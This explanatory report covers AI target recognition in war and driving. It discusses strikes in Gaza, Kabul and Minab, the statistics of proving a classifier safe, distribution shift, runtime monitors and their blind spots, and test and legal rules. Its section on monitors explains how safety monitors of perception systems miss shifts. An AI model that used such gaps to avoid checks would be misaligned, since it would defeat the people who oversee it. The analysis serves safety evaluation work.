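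Israel also uses a system called Gospel, which recommends targets for people to approve. The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024) points out that outsiders do not know how analysts make these decisions or how often they reject a recommendation. It quotes a source from a Guardian investigation who said that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it. If analysts rejected almost nothing, either the recommendations were very good or the review was superficial, and a second check of a random sample could show which.

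### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The people watching him had seen him load containers of water into his car and believed they held explosives.

A military inspector general who investigated the strike cited confirmation bias, the human tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article calls this "a common problem with AI", but trusting a machine too much is a different error, automation bias. The finding is therefore evidence of human error and does not suggest that a classifier was involved.

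Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that the strike took place without assistance from Maven. The full investigation remains classified, so other software may have played a part, but no public evidence shows that it did.

A Just Security article nevertheless suggests that algorithms reviewing drone video may have matched the scenes in Kabul and southern Lebanon to patterns from earlier car bombings and nominated the cars for attack. The Israeli strike in Lebanon, in November 2023, killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters after the family had loaded water containers into a car. The article calls this explanation "a very real possibility" but says it is impossible to know how the targets were selected.

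This is a conjecture with little evidence behind it. The mechanism is plausible, since a classifier trained on car bombings could learn to treat people loading containers as a sign of danger, which would be wrong in a city where families are fleeing with water. But Maven reportedly did not assist in Kabul, which counts against the conjecture in one of the two cases. The resemblance between the cases is also weak evidence, because people in many wars carry water in cars, and observers who expect a bomb can misread the scene without software. The conjecture could be tested if either military disclosed whether an algorithm had flagged the car before a person did.

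One member of the Maven team, by contrast, argued that the ten civilians would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone video sooner. A person detector might have helped if the children were in view early enough for it to find them. But it could not have told whether a closed container held water or explosives, and the car became a target because the military mistook water for explosives. His claim also assumes that the people in charge would have believed the detector over their own interpretation.

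### New findings on the Minab school strike

Commentators have linked the strike on the primary school in Minab to AI more often than any other case. Reports published since the first findings give more detail about how the old military label remained, but they have not identified a classifier that misclassified the building.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database used for the strike. Engineers built it in the 1980s, and it still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff had reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry.

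According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, a year after a commercial satellite image had shown painted walls and a football field. Even the old images may therefore have shown signs of a school, in which case they were more current than the outdated label in the database.

The most detailed account of the decision is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said that an order for an overwhelming first attack on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time to finalise them. Staff entered the site into Maven with its uncorrected military label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had previously taken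 hours took several minutes.

Those officials said that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Software may therefore have contributed to the strike even if no classifier mislabeled an image. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance. Such a ranking starts from the stored description of a site. If a building is wrongly recorded as belonging to a naval force that planners want to disable, it would probably rank high, and a more accurate ranking method would not correct the error.

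Accounts of what went wrong differ in emphasis:

- Former military officials told Semafor that people and not AI were to blame, because staff had fed outdated data into Maven.
- Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calls the strike a man-machine failure, in which AI used old data and nobody checked it against recent satellite images.
- Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) objects to the label "human error", arguing that AI tools may have shaped what the people who made the final decision had in front of them.

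These accounts are compatible on the facts but differ on what to call a failure in which software quickly passes on a false record and people accept it. Völkerrechtsblog reasonably demands that commanders check their tools as well as their targets. But its suggestion that the software itself may have identified the school as a military objective depends on Maven having had a role in the strike, and Völkerrechtsblog attributes any such error to false data.

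The same kind of mistake can happen without modern AI, as it did when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manson told The Verge that, in the American explanation, the embassy had recently moved and not every map had been updated. Somebody became worried and tried to telephone, but could not reach anyone in time. At Minab, too, a correct observation in one place contradicted a false record in another, and the faster process left less time for anyone to notice.

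In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission gave a partly different explanation. It said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that directing the attack at the school was reckless and that there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. The intelligence could have contributed to the strike alongside the outdated label or been the main reason for it, and either could have happened without a classifier failing.

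The school's surroundings are also in dispute. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that a US commander called the investigation complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school itself. Both statements could be true if the database treated the whole compound as one site. The label would then have been right for some buildings but wrong for the school, and correcting it would have required redrawing the site's boundary as well as relabelling the school.

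The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats a CNN report in which three sources said staff had been warned repeatedly to re-verify outdated target intelligence. If they are right, the age of the data was a known risk, and a better detector of unfamiliar images would not have addressed it. The missing safeguard was the staff and procedures for checking targets, and the Pentagon had recently cut its civilian-protection teams.

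Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies, but gave no count of the errors it missed or the correct records it questioned. Simpler checks might catch many cases, since the school was listed online. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. An image classifier could also check targets, but the satellite classifiers in the land-use experiments were poor at recognising both schools and military facilities, so many of its warnings would probably be wrong.

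The Pentagon has not released its own findings. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April 2026 and US Central Command has held it since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. That article credits Bloomberg with the findings about outdated imagery and overuse of AI, which also appear in the Los Angeles Times, so their appearance in several newspapers is not independent confirmation.

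The full report could establish that a classifier contributed only by showing that it gave an image of the school a wrong score and that somebody relied on that score. Investigators could also check Maven's logs for how high the site ranked with its military label, then change the label to "school" and rerun the ranking to see whether the site still appeared on the list.

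## What a test sample can prove before deployment

A test can support, at most, an estimated error rate, with a confidence interval, for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. For example, if a detector misses 2 of 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians in Karlsruhe, its estimated miss rate is 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. That interval applies to pedestrians in Karlsruhe at the times and places where the testers filmed. Extending it to another city requires an assumption, because no test can cover every change in conditions.

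### The rule for zero failures

Suppose a detector encounters n children in a test and misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. With 3,000 child encounters and no misses, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 0.1 per cent. One miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent, and two to about 6.3/n, or 0.21 per cent.

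Independence is hard to achieve. If the 3,000 encounters are video frames of the same 30 children, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent encounters would, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the supplier reports every test. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions of a detector, each on a separate sample of 3,000 children, and every version has a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent. Any one version has a 5 per cent chance of missing no children, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses none is about 40 per cent. A good detector can also fail, since one with a true miss rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the standard, has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one child in 3,000.

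### Proving that a car is safe by driving it

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety in this way. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The paper also calculates the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two more ambitious claims.

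| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

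The second claim needs so many miles because the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths before anyone could estimate the rate that precisely. The third distance gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the zero-failure calculation, but the calculation would apply only if nobody had died in any crash and the system had stayed the same throughout. Waymo's total combines several versions of its hardware and software. The company does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

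The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because such injuries are more common than deaths. Waymo's figures to March 2026, covering 220.6 million miles, imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the underlying data.

The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. The cars had no serious-injury crash there in 5.4 million miles, which appears in Waymo's data as a 100 per cent reduction. But the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.56 such crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.23. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1.2 of these crashes on average, and about a 29 per cent chance of having none. The Atlanta evidence is clearer for crashes causing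 any injury, of which the cars had about 5 and human drivers would have had about 35.

An average over several cities can also hide differences between them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall and 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

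The mileage provides no direct evidence about conditions the cars have not met. According to Waymo, the cities in its analysis have no significant snowfall, so n is effectively zero for snow and the rule gives no useful bound. The analysis also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage and failures. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who has worked on the same problem counters that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety beforehand. The researcher's group therefore asks how much safe driving adds to that confidence.

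How confident a test should make someone that a system is safe depends heavily on how confident they were before it. Suppose a car is either five times safer than human drivers or five times more dangerous, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that it was the safer kind should now be about 99 per cent sure, while someone who was 50 per cent sure should now be about 93 per cent sure. The second person should still see about a 7 per cent chance that the car is five times more dangerous than human drivers.

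### A perfect score that hides a weakness

In a hypothetical test, a person detector misses none of 10,000 people, only 100 of whom belong to a rare group, such as wheelchair users.

| Group | People in the test | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Rare | 100 | 0 | 3% |

The detector may be equally good for both groups, but the evidence for the rare group is about a hundred times weaker. If the two bounds are weighted by the test's own mix, the result is reassuring:

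0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 3% ≈ 0.06%

Now suppose the detector goes to a hospital entrance, where 30 per cent of the people it meets belong to the rare group:

0.70 × 0.03% + 0.30 × 3% ≈ 0.9%

The limit is now 15 times higher, although the detector and both groups are unchanged. Testers can be at least 90 per cent confident that both groups' bounds are correct, because each bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of being too low. With ten groups, testers can be sure of only 50 per cent confidence by the same reasoning. They can restore 95 per cent confidence across all ten by calculating each bound at 99.5 per cent confidence, which raises it from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

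The test sample would need 9,900 members of the rare group to provide evidence as strong as that for the common group. The datasets in the study of eight pedestrian detectors contained 591 children, so even if a detector had missed none of them, the result would have shown only that its miss rate for children was below about 0.5 per cent.

### Ways to get more from a test

**Reporting by group** is the simplest improvement. If the supplier in the example publishes both bounds, a hospital can calculate the limit for its own mix of people. The calculation assumes that the members of each group look the same to the detector in the test and in use. It is not valid if there is covariate shift within a group, for example when testers film children in summer clothes and the car is used around children in winter coats. It also can't account for groups that nobody thought to record.

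**Reweighting the test cases** adjusts the estimate for a new mix without dividing people into separate reports. Each case gets a weight wᵢ, which is how much more common such a case is in deployment than in the test:

estimated error = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ

In the example, each member of the rare group has a weight of 30, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.7. A single miss in the rare group would raise the estimated miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.01 without weighting. If there are no misses, the estimate is zero with or without weighting, but weighting makes it much less certain. The effective size of the test falls from 10,000 people to about 1,050, according to a standard formula that assumes similar miss rates in both groups.

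Waymo applies the same idea to its human benchmark, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. However, its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. Reweighting can only correct for measured differences. It can correct for a change in the mix of inputs or categories, but it fails under covariate shift if the new inputs never occurred in the test, because there is nothing to give more weight to. It also fails under concept shift, because the old labels are no longer correct.

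**Conformal prediction** makes the classifier output a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers set aside, for example, 999 labelled cases and score each by how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as a limit. For a new case, the system outputs every label whose score is within the limit. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the set contains that label at least 95 per cent of the time. A car could then brake whenever the set includes "person".

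Conformal prediction works with any classifier, though a poor one will produce large sets of little use. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could omit the correct label for every case in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total. If that group then grew to 30 per cent, the share of sets containing the correct label could fall from 95 per cent to about 67 per cent. Covariate, label and concept shift can each break the guarantee. Reweighting the scores can restore it under covariate shift, but this needs the same assumptions as reweighting a test.

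**Simulation** provides cases that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. Kalra and Paddock list it among the methods that could supplement road tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

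These results assume that the simulated system receives what its sensors would have recorded on the road. If the simulator gives the planning software the position of every pedestrian, it tests the planning but not the person detector. If it draws artificial images instead, they differ from real ones, and this covariate shift may hide an error or create one. Simulation also cannot reveal concept shift, because the simulator's designers decide what each object is. If they place a military building where there is now a school, millions of simulated cases will repeat the error.

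**Deliberate stress tests** look for failures by changing one condition at a time, as the track tests did with reflective strips. *ControlledShifts (2026)* applies this approach to software that predicts where road users will go next. It varies driving situations in three ways and combines the results into a score for quality and stability. The score is relative to a reference model, and a good reference is difficult to choose. A model that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity is easy to interpret but performs too poorly for the comparison to be very informative.

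A stress test can show that a weakness exists, but it cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers choose how often each condition occurs. It also cannot show how a classifier handles kinds of covariate shift that the testers did not try. *ControlledShifts* acknowledges that its three types of variation do not include every shift a system may meet. A stress test will also miss concept shift if the testers keep using the old labels.

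**A small labelled sample from the new place** is the only one of these methods that can reveal all three kinds of shift. Detavernier and De Bock argue that the part of uncertainty that comes from distribution shift can be reduced only with labelled data from the new setting. A sample of 30 people is enough to reveal a severe failure. If the detector misses 20 per cent of people there, the chance of at least one miss among the 30 is 99.9 per cent. If it misses 1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent, the sample would need about 300 people without a miss.

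Engineers who check only the boxes a detector has drawn will find false alarms but never a person it missed. To find missed people, somebody has to search the original footage independently of the detector, at randomly chosen times. The result applies only to the period sampled, so it does not cover any later shift. If the labelling instructions stay the same, the test also leaves any validity gap in place.

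### Limits based on distance from the training data

Engineers could switch a classifier off when conditions move too far from those in training, instead of proving that it works everywhere. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) proposes measuring the distance between a new image and a training image, and handing control to a human when that distance passes a limit.

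Researchers trained networks to steer a car in a simple driving simulator, then brightened or darkened the images by changing pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 120. Steering was still acceptable with a change of 40. At 80 the car only just followed the road, and at 120 the steering failed. The researchers therefore treated a change of 40 as safe.

The preferred measure of distance compares how many pixels of each brightness the two images contain. An overlap of 1 means the counts are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The system accepts the network's output if the overlap is greater than 0.40.

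The published results for 20 random pairs of images can be used to check this limit. All 20 pairs passed when the second image was unchanged, and none passed when its pixel values were raised or lowered by 80. But when the values were raised or lowered by 40, which the study treats as safe, 14 of the 40 comparisons fell below the limit of 0.40, so the rule would have handed control to a human unnecessarily in about a third of these cases.

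A more basic problem is that the measure ignores where the pixels are. Randomly rearranging the pixels of a street photograph would leave the overlap at 1, although nobody could recognise the street. The limit would also fail to detect a covariate shift that doesn't change brightness, such as people in a new town walking in the road instead of on the pavement, or a concept shift, such as a barracks becoming a school. The experiment shows that a distance limit can work for the one change the distance was designed to measure. It tested steering, not the detection of people, and it used stored images, so a steering error did not change the next image the network received.

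Distances between the features inside a network can respond to more kinds of change. *SEVI (2026)* applies the Mahalanobis distance to the features of a network that judges whether a robot's actions are safe as it plugs in a USB cable. This distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, relative to the data's usual spread. It averaged about 1.2 in familiar conditions, but more than 8.5 when the researchers added unfamiliar objects or changed the cable.

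The separation is clear, but the researchers made the changes deliberately, and the distance does not show whether the network's classifications were wrong. The distance can also be small for an unfamiliar object, as it was when the network produced similar features for dogs and cats.

### Monitoring after deployment

A monitor checks a system in use and raises an alarm when its output may be unreliable. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence is low. This can catch inputs that fit more than one label the classifier has learned, such as a blurred shape that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Detavernier and De Bock explain that one minus the highest class probability would equal the chance of an error if the classifier had learned the true distribution of the cases it meets. Under distribution shift it has not, so the score becomes less reliable when it is most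 needed. The experimental missile detector, whose confidence was far higher than its accuracy, would have triggered few such alarms.

Novelty alarms, which use out-of-distribution detection, can catch an obviously altered image or an object with unusual features, but not a familiar-looking image whose correct label has changed. Their test results may also be a poor guide to real use. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions (2024)*, a survey of such monitors, most studies of shifted images created the shift by corrupting test images or changing the weather and light in a simulator. A monitor that detects artificial fog may still miss a real change, such as a new style of clothing.

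False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. In the comparison of 14 image networks, the methods let through most unfamiliar images even at a threshold that rejected 5 per cent of familiar ones. At that threshold, a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real problem.

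Some changes are easier to notice over many images than in one. In the toy example with two cues, a monitor that tracked how often the cues disagreed would detect the move to the new town after a few dozen images, but by then the detector might already have missed several people.

Other changes can be detected without analysing images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* gives the example of a hospital robot whose job changes from cleaning to delivery, so it encounters a different distribution of data in the same building. Another example is a car that takes a tunnel because its usual bridge is closed. A simple rule could detect these changes by comparing the robot's task or the car's position with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work.

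Engineers also have to test the monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors (2022)* proposes judging a monitor by its effect on both safety and mission completion, since a monitor that constantly stopped the machine would keep it safe but prevent it from completing its mission. In practice, engineers estimate these effects on a fixed dataset and assume that it represents the operational design domain. If wheelchair users are rare in that dataset, the evidence that the monitor protects them is as weak as the evidence that the detector does.

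### Why an alarm needs a safe fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine can do something safer in the time that remains. At 72 km/h, roughly the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car travels 20 metres a second. An alarm one second before a collision may reduce the speed of the impact, but it leaves a distracted driver too little time to understand the situation and take over. Sikar and Garcez's proposal to hand control to a human therefore works only if the human is watching and has enough time to act.

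Designers have to choose a fallback for each use of a classifier and test it separately. For a car in fog, slowing down early is better than stopping suddenly, which on a fast road endangers the people behind. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so it needs a safe place to land. A weapon choosing a target could hold fire, but a system that defends people against incoming missiles may expose them if it does the same.

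The fallback should also depend as little as possible on the classifier that caused the alarm. If a car pulls onto the verge because its person detector has become unreliable, it needs another way to make sure nobody is standing there. It could use a separate radar, if the radar works in those conditions, or a route that the operator has already closed to pedestrians.

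## What official test rules require and where experts disagree

Official rules for cars and weapons both call for testing before use, but neither sets a maximum rate at which a classifier may miss or misidentify people. The car rules are more specific because regulators can describe a road scenario precisely enough for a laboratory to repeat it. The weapons rules mostly specify what an attacker must do and leave each state to decide how much evidence is enough.

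### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, such as a car whose camera works but whose classifier misses a crouching child. A camera that stops working falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

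| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car stops for an adult in ordinary clothes | Tests show that the car does not brake for someone in reflective strips |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a person carrying a mattress, but the car would stop | Nobody has tested a person carrying a mattress, and the car would not stop |

For a known unsafe scenario, engineers can retrain the detector, add a sensor or stop the car from driving in those conditions, and then test again. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios by driving on public roads, running varied simulations and working out what could confuse each sensor. Before release, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard gives no single figure for what counts as acceptable.

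Past discoveries give some indication of how many unknown scenarios remain. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 500 detection failures, and 40 kinds of failure have occurred only once, the next failure has about an 8 per cent chance of being a new kind. The estimate applies only while the fleet stays in the same conditions.

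An operational design domain narrows the manufacturer's claim, which makes it easier to test. "The car detects pedestrians" becomes, for example, "the car detects pedestrians on these mapped streets, without snow, at up to 70 km/h", and testers need to sample only those streets and conditions. But a domain usually describes roads, weather and speed, not people. Any city's domain includes children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, so a narrow domain does not reduce the need to test for them. The car must also detect when it leaves the domain, for instance when fog forms during a trip.

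A taxi company can keep its cars within a mapped area, but pedestrian braking in a privately owned car has to work wherever the owner drives, so a narrow domain is much less useful for it.

### The US rule on pedestrian braking

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a rule that requires automatic braking for pedestrians. Most manufacturers must fit it to all new passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds by September 1, 2029, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The president of IIHS, quoted by Carrier Management (2024), welcomed the requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark as well as by day, but called the long wait unnecessary.

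NHTSA has since made small changes. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and NHTSA's notice of the same title (2025) delayed the correction's effective date.

To pass the rule's tests, a car must not touch the dummy. Adult dummies cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, in daylight and, in some scenarios, in the dark. The child dummy runs out from behind parked cars and appears only in daylight tests, although image studies suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults.

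The tests also leave out wheelchair users, cyclists, reflective clothing and cars turning at a junction. A car that does not respond to a person in reflective strips, as happened with two of the three cars in the IIHS study, could still pass. The rule checks for unnecessary braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between parked vehicles, but it does not use objects that resemble a person. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards. In the terms of ISO 21448, a pass shows that the car is safe in a short list of known scenarios.

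### What the law of war requires of an attacker

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties that apply to target recognition. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though the country accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined a treaty.

- **Article 48** requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives.
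- **Article 50** requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- **Article 52** creates a similar presumption for places normally used by civilians, such as schools, houses and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that they are not helping military action.
- **Article 57** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.
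- **Article 36** requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be prohibited in some or all circumstances.

Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as people who do not belong to the armed forces or similar groups. This definition suits classifiers poorly because they learn a category from examples of its members. In the image experiments, an "anything else" category worked only for objects similar to its training examples. Civilians vary so widely that training examples may not cover them all.

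The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 200 people a 95 per cent probability of being a fighter, about ten of them are civilians, and the scores do not identify which ones. The classifier may not be well calibrated in a new place. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that the presumption in Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, which also sets no numerical threshold.

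Article 36 is the closest thing in Additional Protocol I to a testing rule, since reviewers can hardly judge a weapon's lawful uses without knowing how it performs. It leaves the method to each state and does not require anyone to publish the results. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only recommends targets to people.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's guidebook

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains its central distinction. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase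 with no agreed definition.

The directive calls for realistic tests, including some against an enemy who adapts. After changing a system, engineers must test it again to check that its safety features still work. If a modified weapon's algorithms, intended surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved, senior officials may have to review it again. These are sensible triggers for catching covariate shift, but somebody has to notice that the surroundings have changed and decide that the difference is substantial. Concept shift is harder to catch this way, because neither the weapon nor its intended surroundings change when a barracks becomes a school.

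The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, gives more detailed advice. It warns that test data may be unrealistic, unavailable or inadequate, and that learned components have "unknown performance in untested scenarios". On data coverage, it has a chapter on test adequacy and describes automated searches for the conditions in which a system starts to fail. It also addresses changed conditions by discussing evolving missions, monitoring during operation and testing after the military has accepted a system.

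The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so it can recommend broad coverage but not require it. It also excludes systems that help people make decisions but do not act physically. It therefore covers a drone that finds a target by itself, but not software that recommends the same target to an officer. The Maven Smart System, which people used to choose targets before the Minab strike, appears to fall under this exclusion.

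The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending, and as of December 2 there was no public sign of a new version. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force, although the Pentagon could have changed it without an announcement.

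NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These accounts can both be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

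### How closely programmes follow the rules

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

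Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might not yet exist. The three uncertain answers still matter because testing before deployment cannot find a shift that happens later. GAO also found that the Pentagon's general test policies did not fully match leading practices, which include involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a product develops.

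Pressure for speed could make retesting less frequent. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on counter-drone weapons that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. Under the order, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

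This avoids wasted work if nothing relevant has changed, and a commander under drone attack has good reason to want a quick answer. Its effect on classifiers depends on what counts as a material change. If a detector trained over desert is moved to a city near an airport, the system and its use stay the same, but it will encounter different birds, aircraft and buildings. Reviewers who look only for changes in hardware or software would miss these differences.

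A Senate committee proposed stronger rules in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, specify criteria for testing and require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Such records would make it easier to tell a classifier's error from stale data or a human mistake. The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of this work, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

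### Whether civilian status can be seen

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that testing cannot solve the problem, because a person's legal status can depend on facts that an image does not show. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets direct participation as an act that is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other.

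A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and a drone's camera can record the same pixels in both cases. The correct label depends on his purpose, so more pictures of men digging would not help a classifier tell the two cases apart.

Surrender can change a person's status in seconds. Article 41 protects someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. People may express that intention by dropping their weapons, raising their hands, waving a white cloth or climbing out of a vehicle. Someone about to throw a grenade may also raise their arms, and fighters sometimes fake surrender, although the Protocol forbids it. A classifier could detect raised hands almost perfectly and still have a validity gap, because the law protects people who intend to surrender, and raised hands do not always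 show that intention.

Aid workers are also hard to classify. Just Security points out that they often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use radios heavily and stay in regular contact with armed groups. Military forces do all of these things too. In April 2024, Israel struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy. The strike shows that visible markings may not protect people even when humans are responsible for the attack, though it does not show that a classifier failed.

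People who favour machine recognition reply that soldiers cannot see intentions either. An officer watching the man by the road on a screen sees the same image as the classifier. They take the argument to show that an image is not enough for anyone, and say a machine that also received phone data, maps and earlier video could do better than a person with the image alone.

The critics answer that people can gather new evidence, while most classifiers only interpret the evidence they receive. A soldier can shout a warning, ask a local officer about the ditch, telephone a hospital or wait until morning. This reply is strong when the soldier has the time and means to do these things, but much weaker when a person has 20 seconds to approve a name on a list, as the sources on Lavender described. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which human process the machine would replace.

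### Machines compared with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that the fair standard for a machine is how soldiers actually behave. Soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and they often behave badly. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A machine does not need to protect its own life, so its designers can have it hold fire when a soldier might shoot first. If it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, more civilians will die if militaries refuse to use it.

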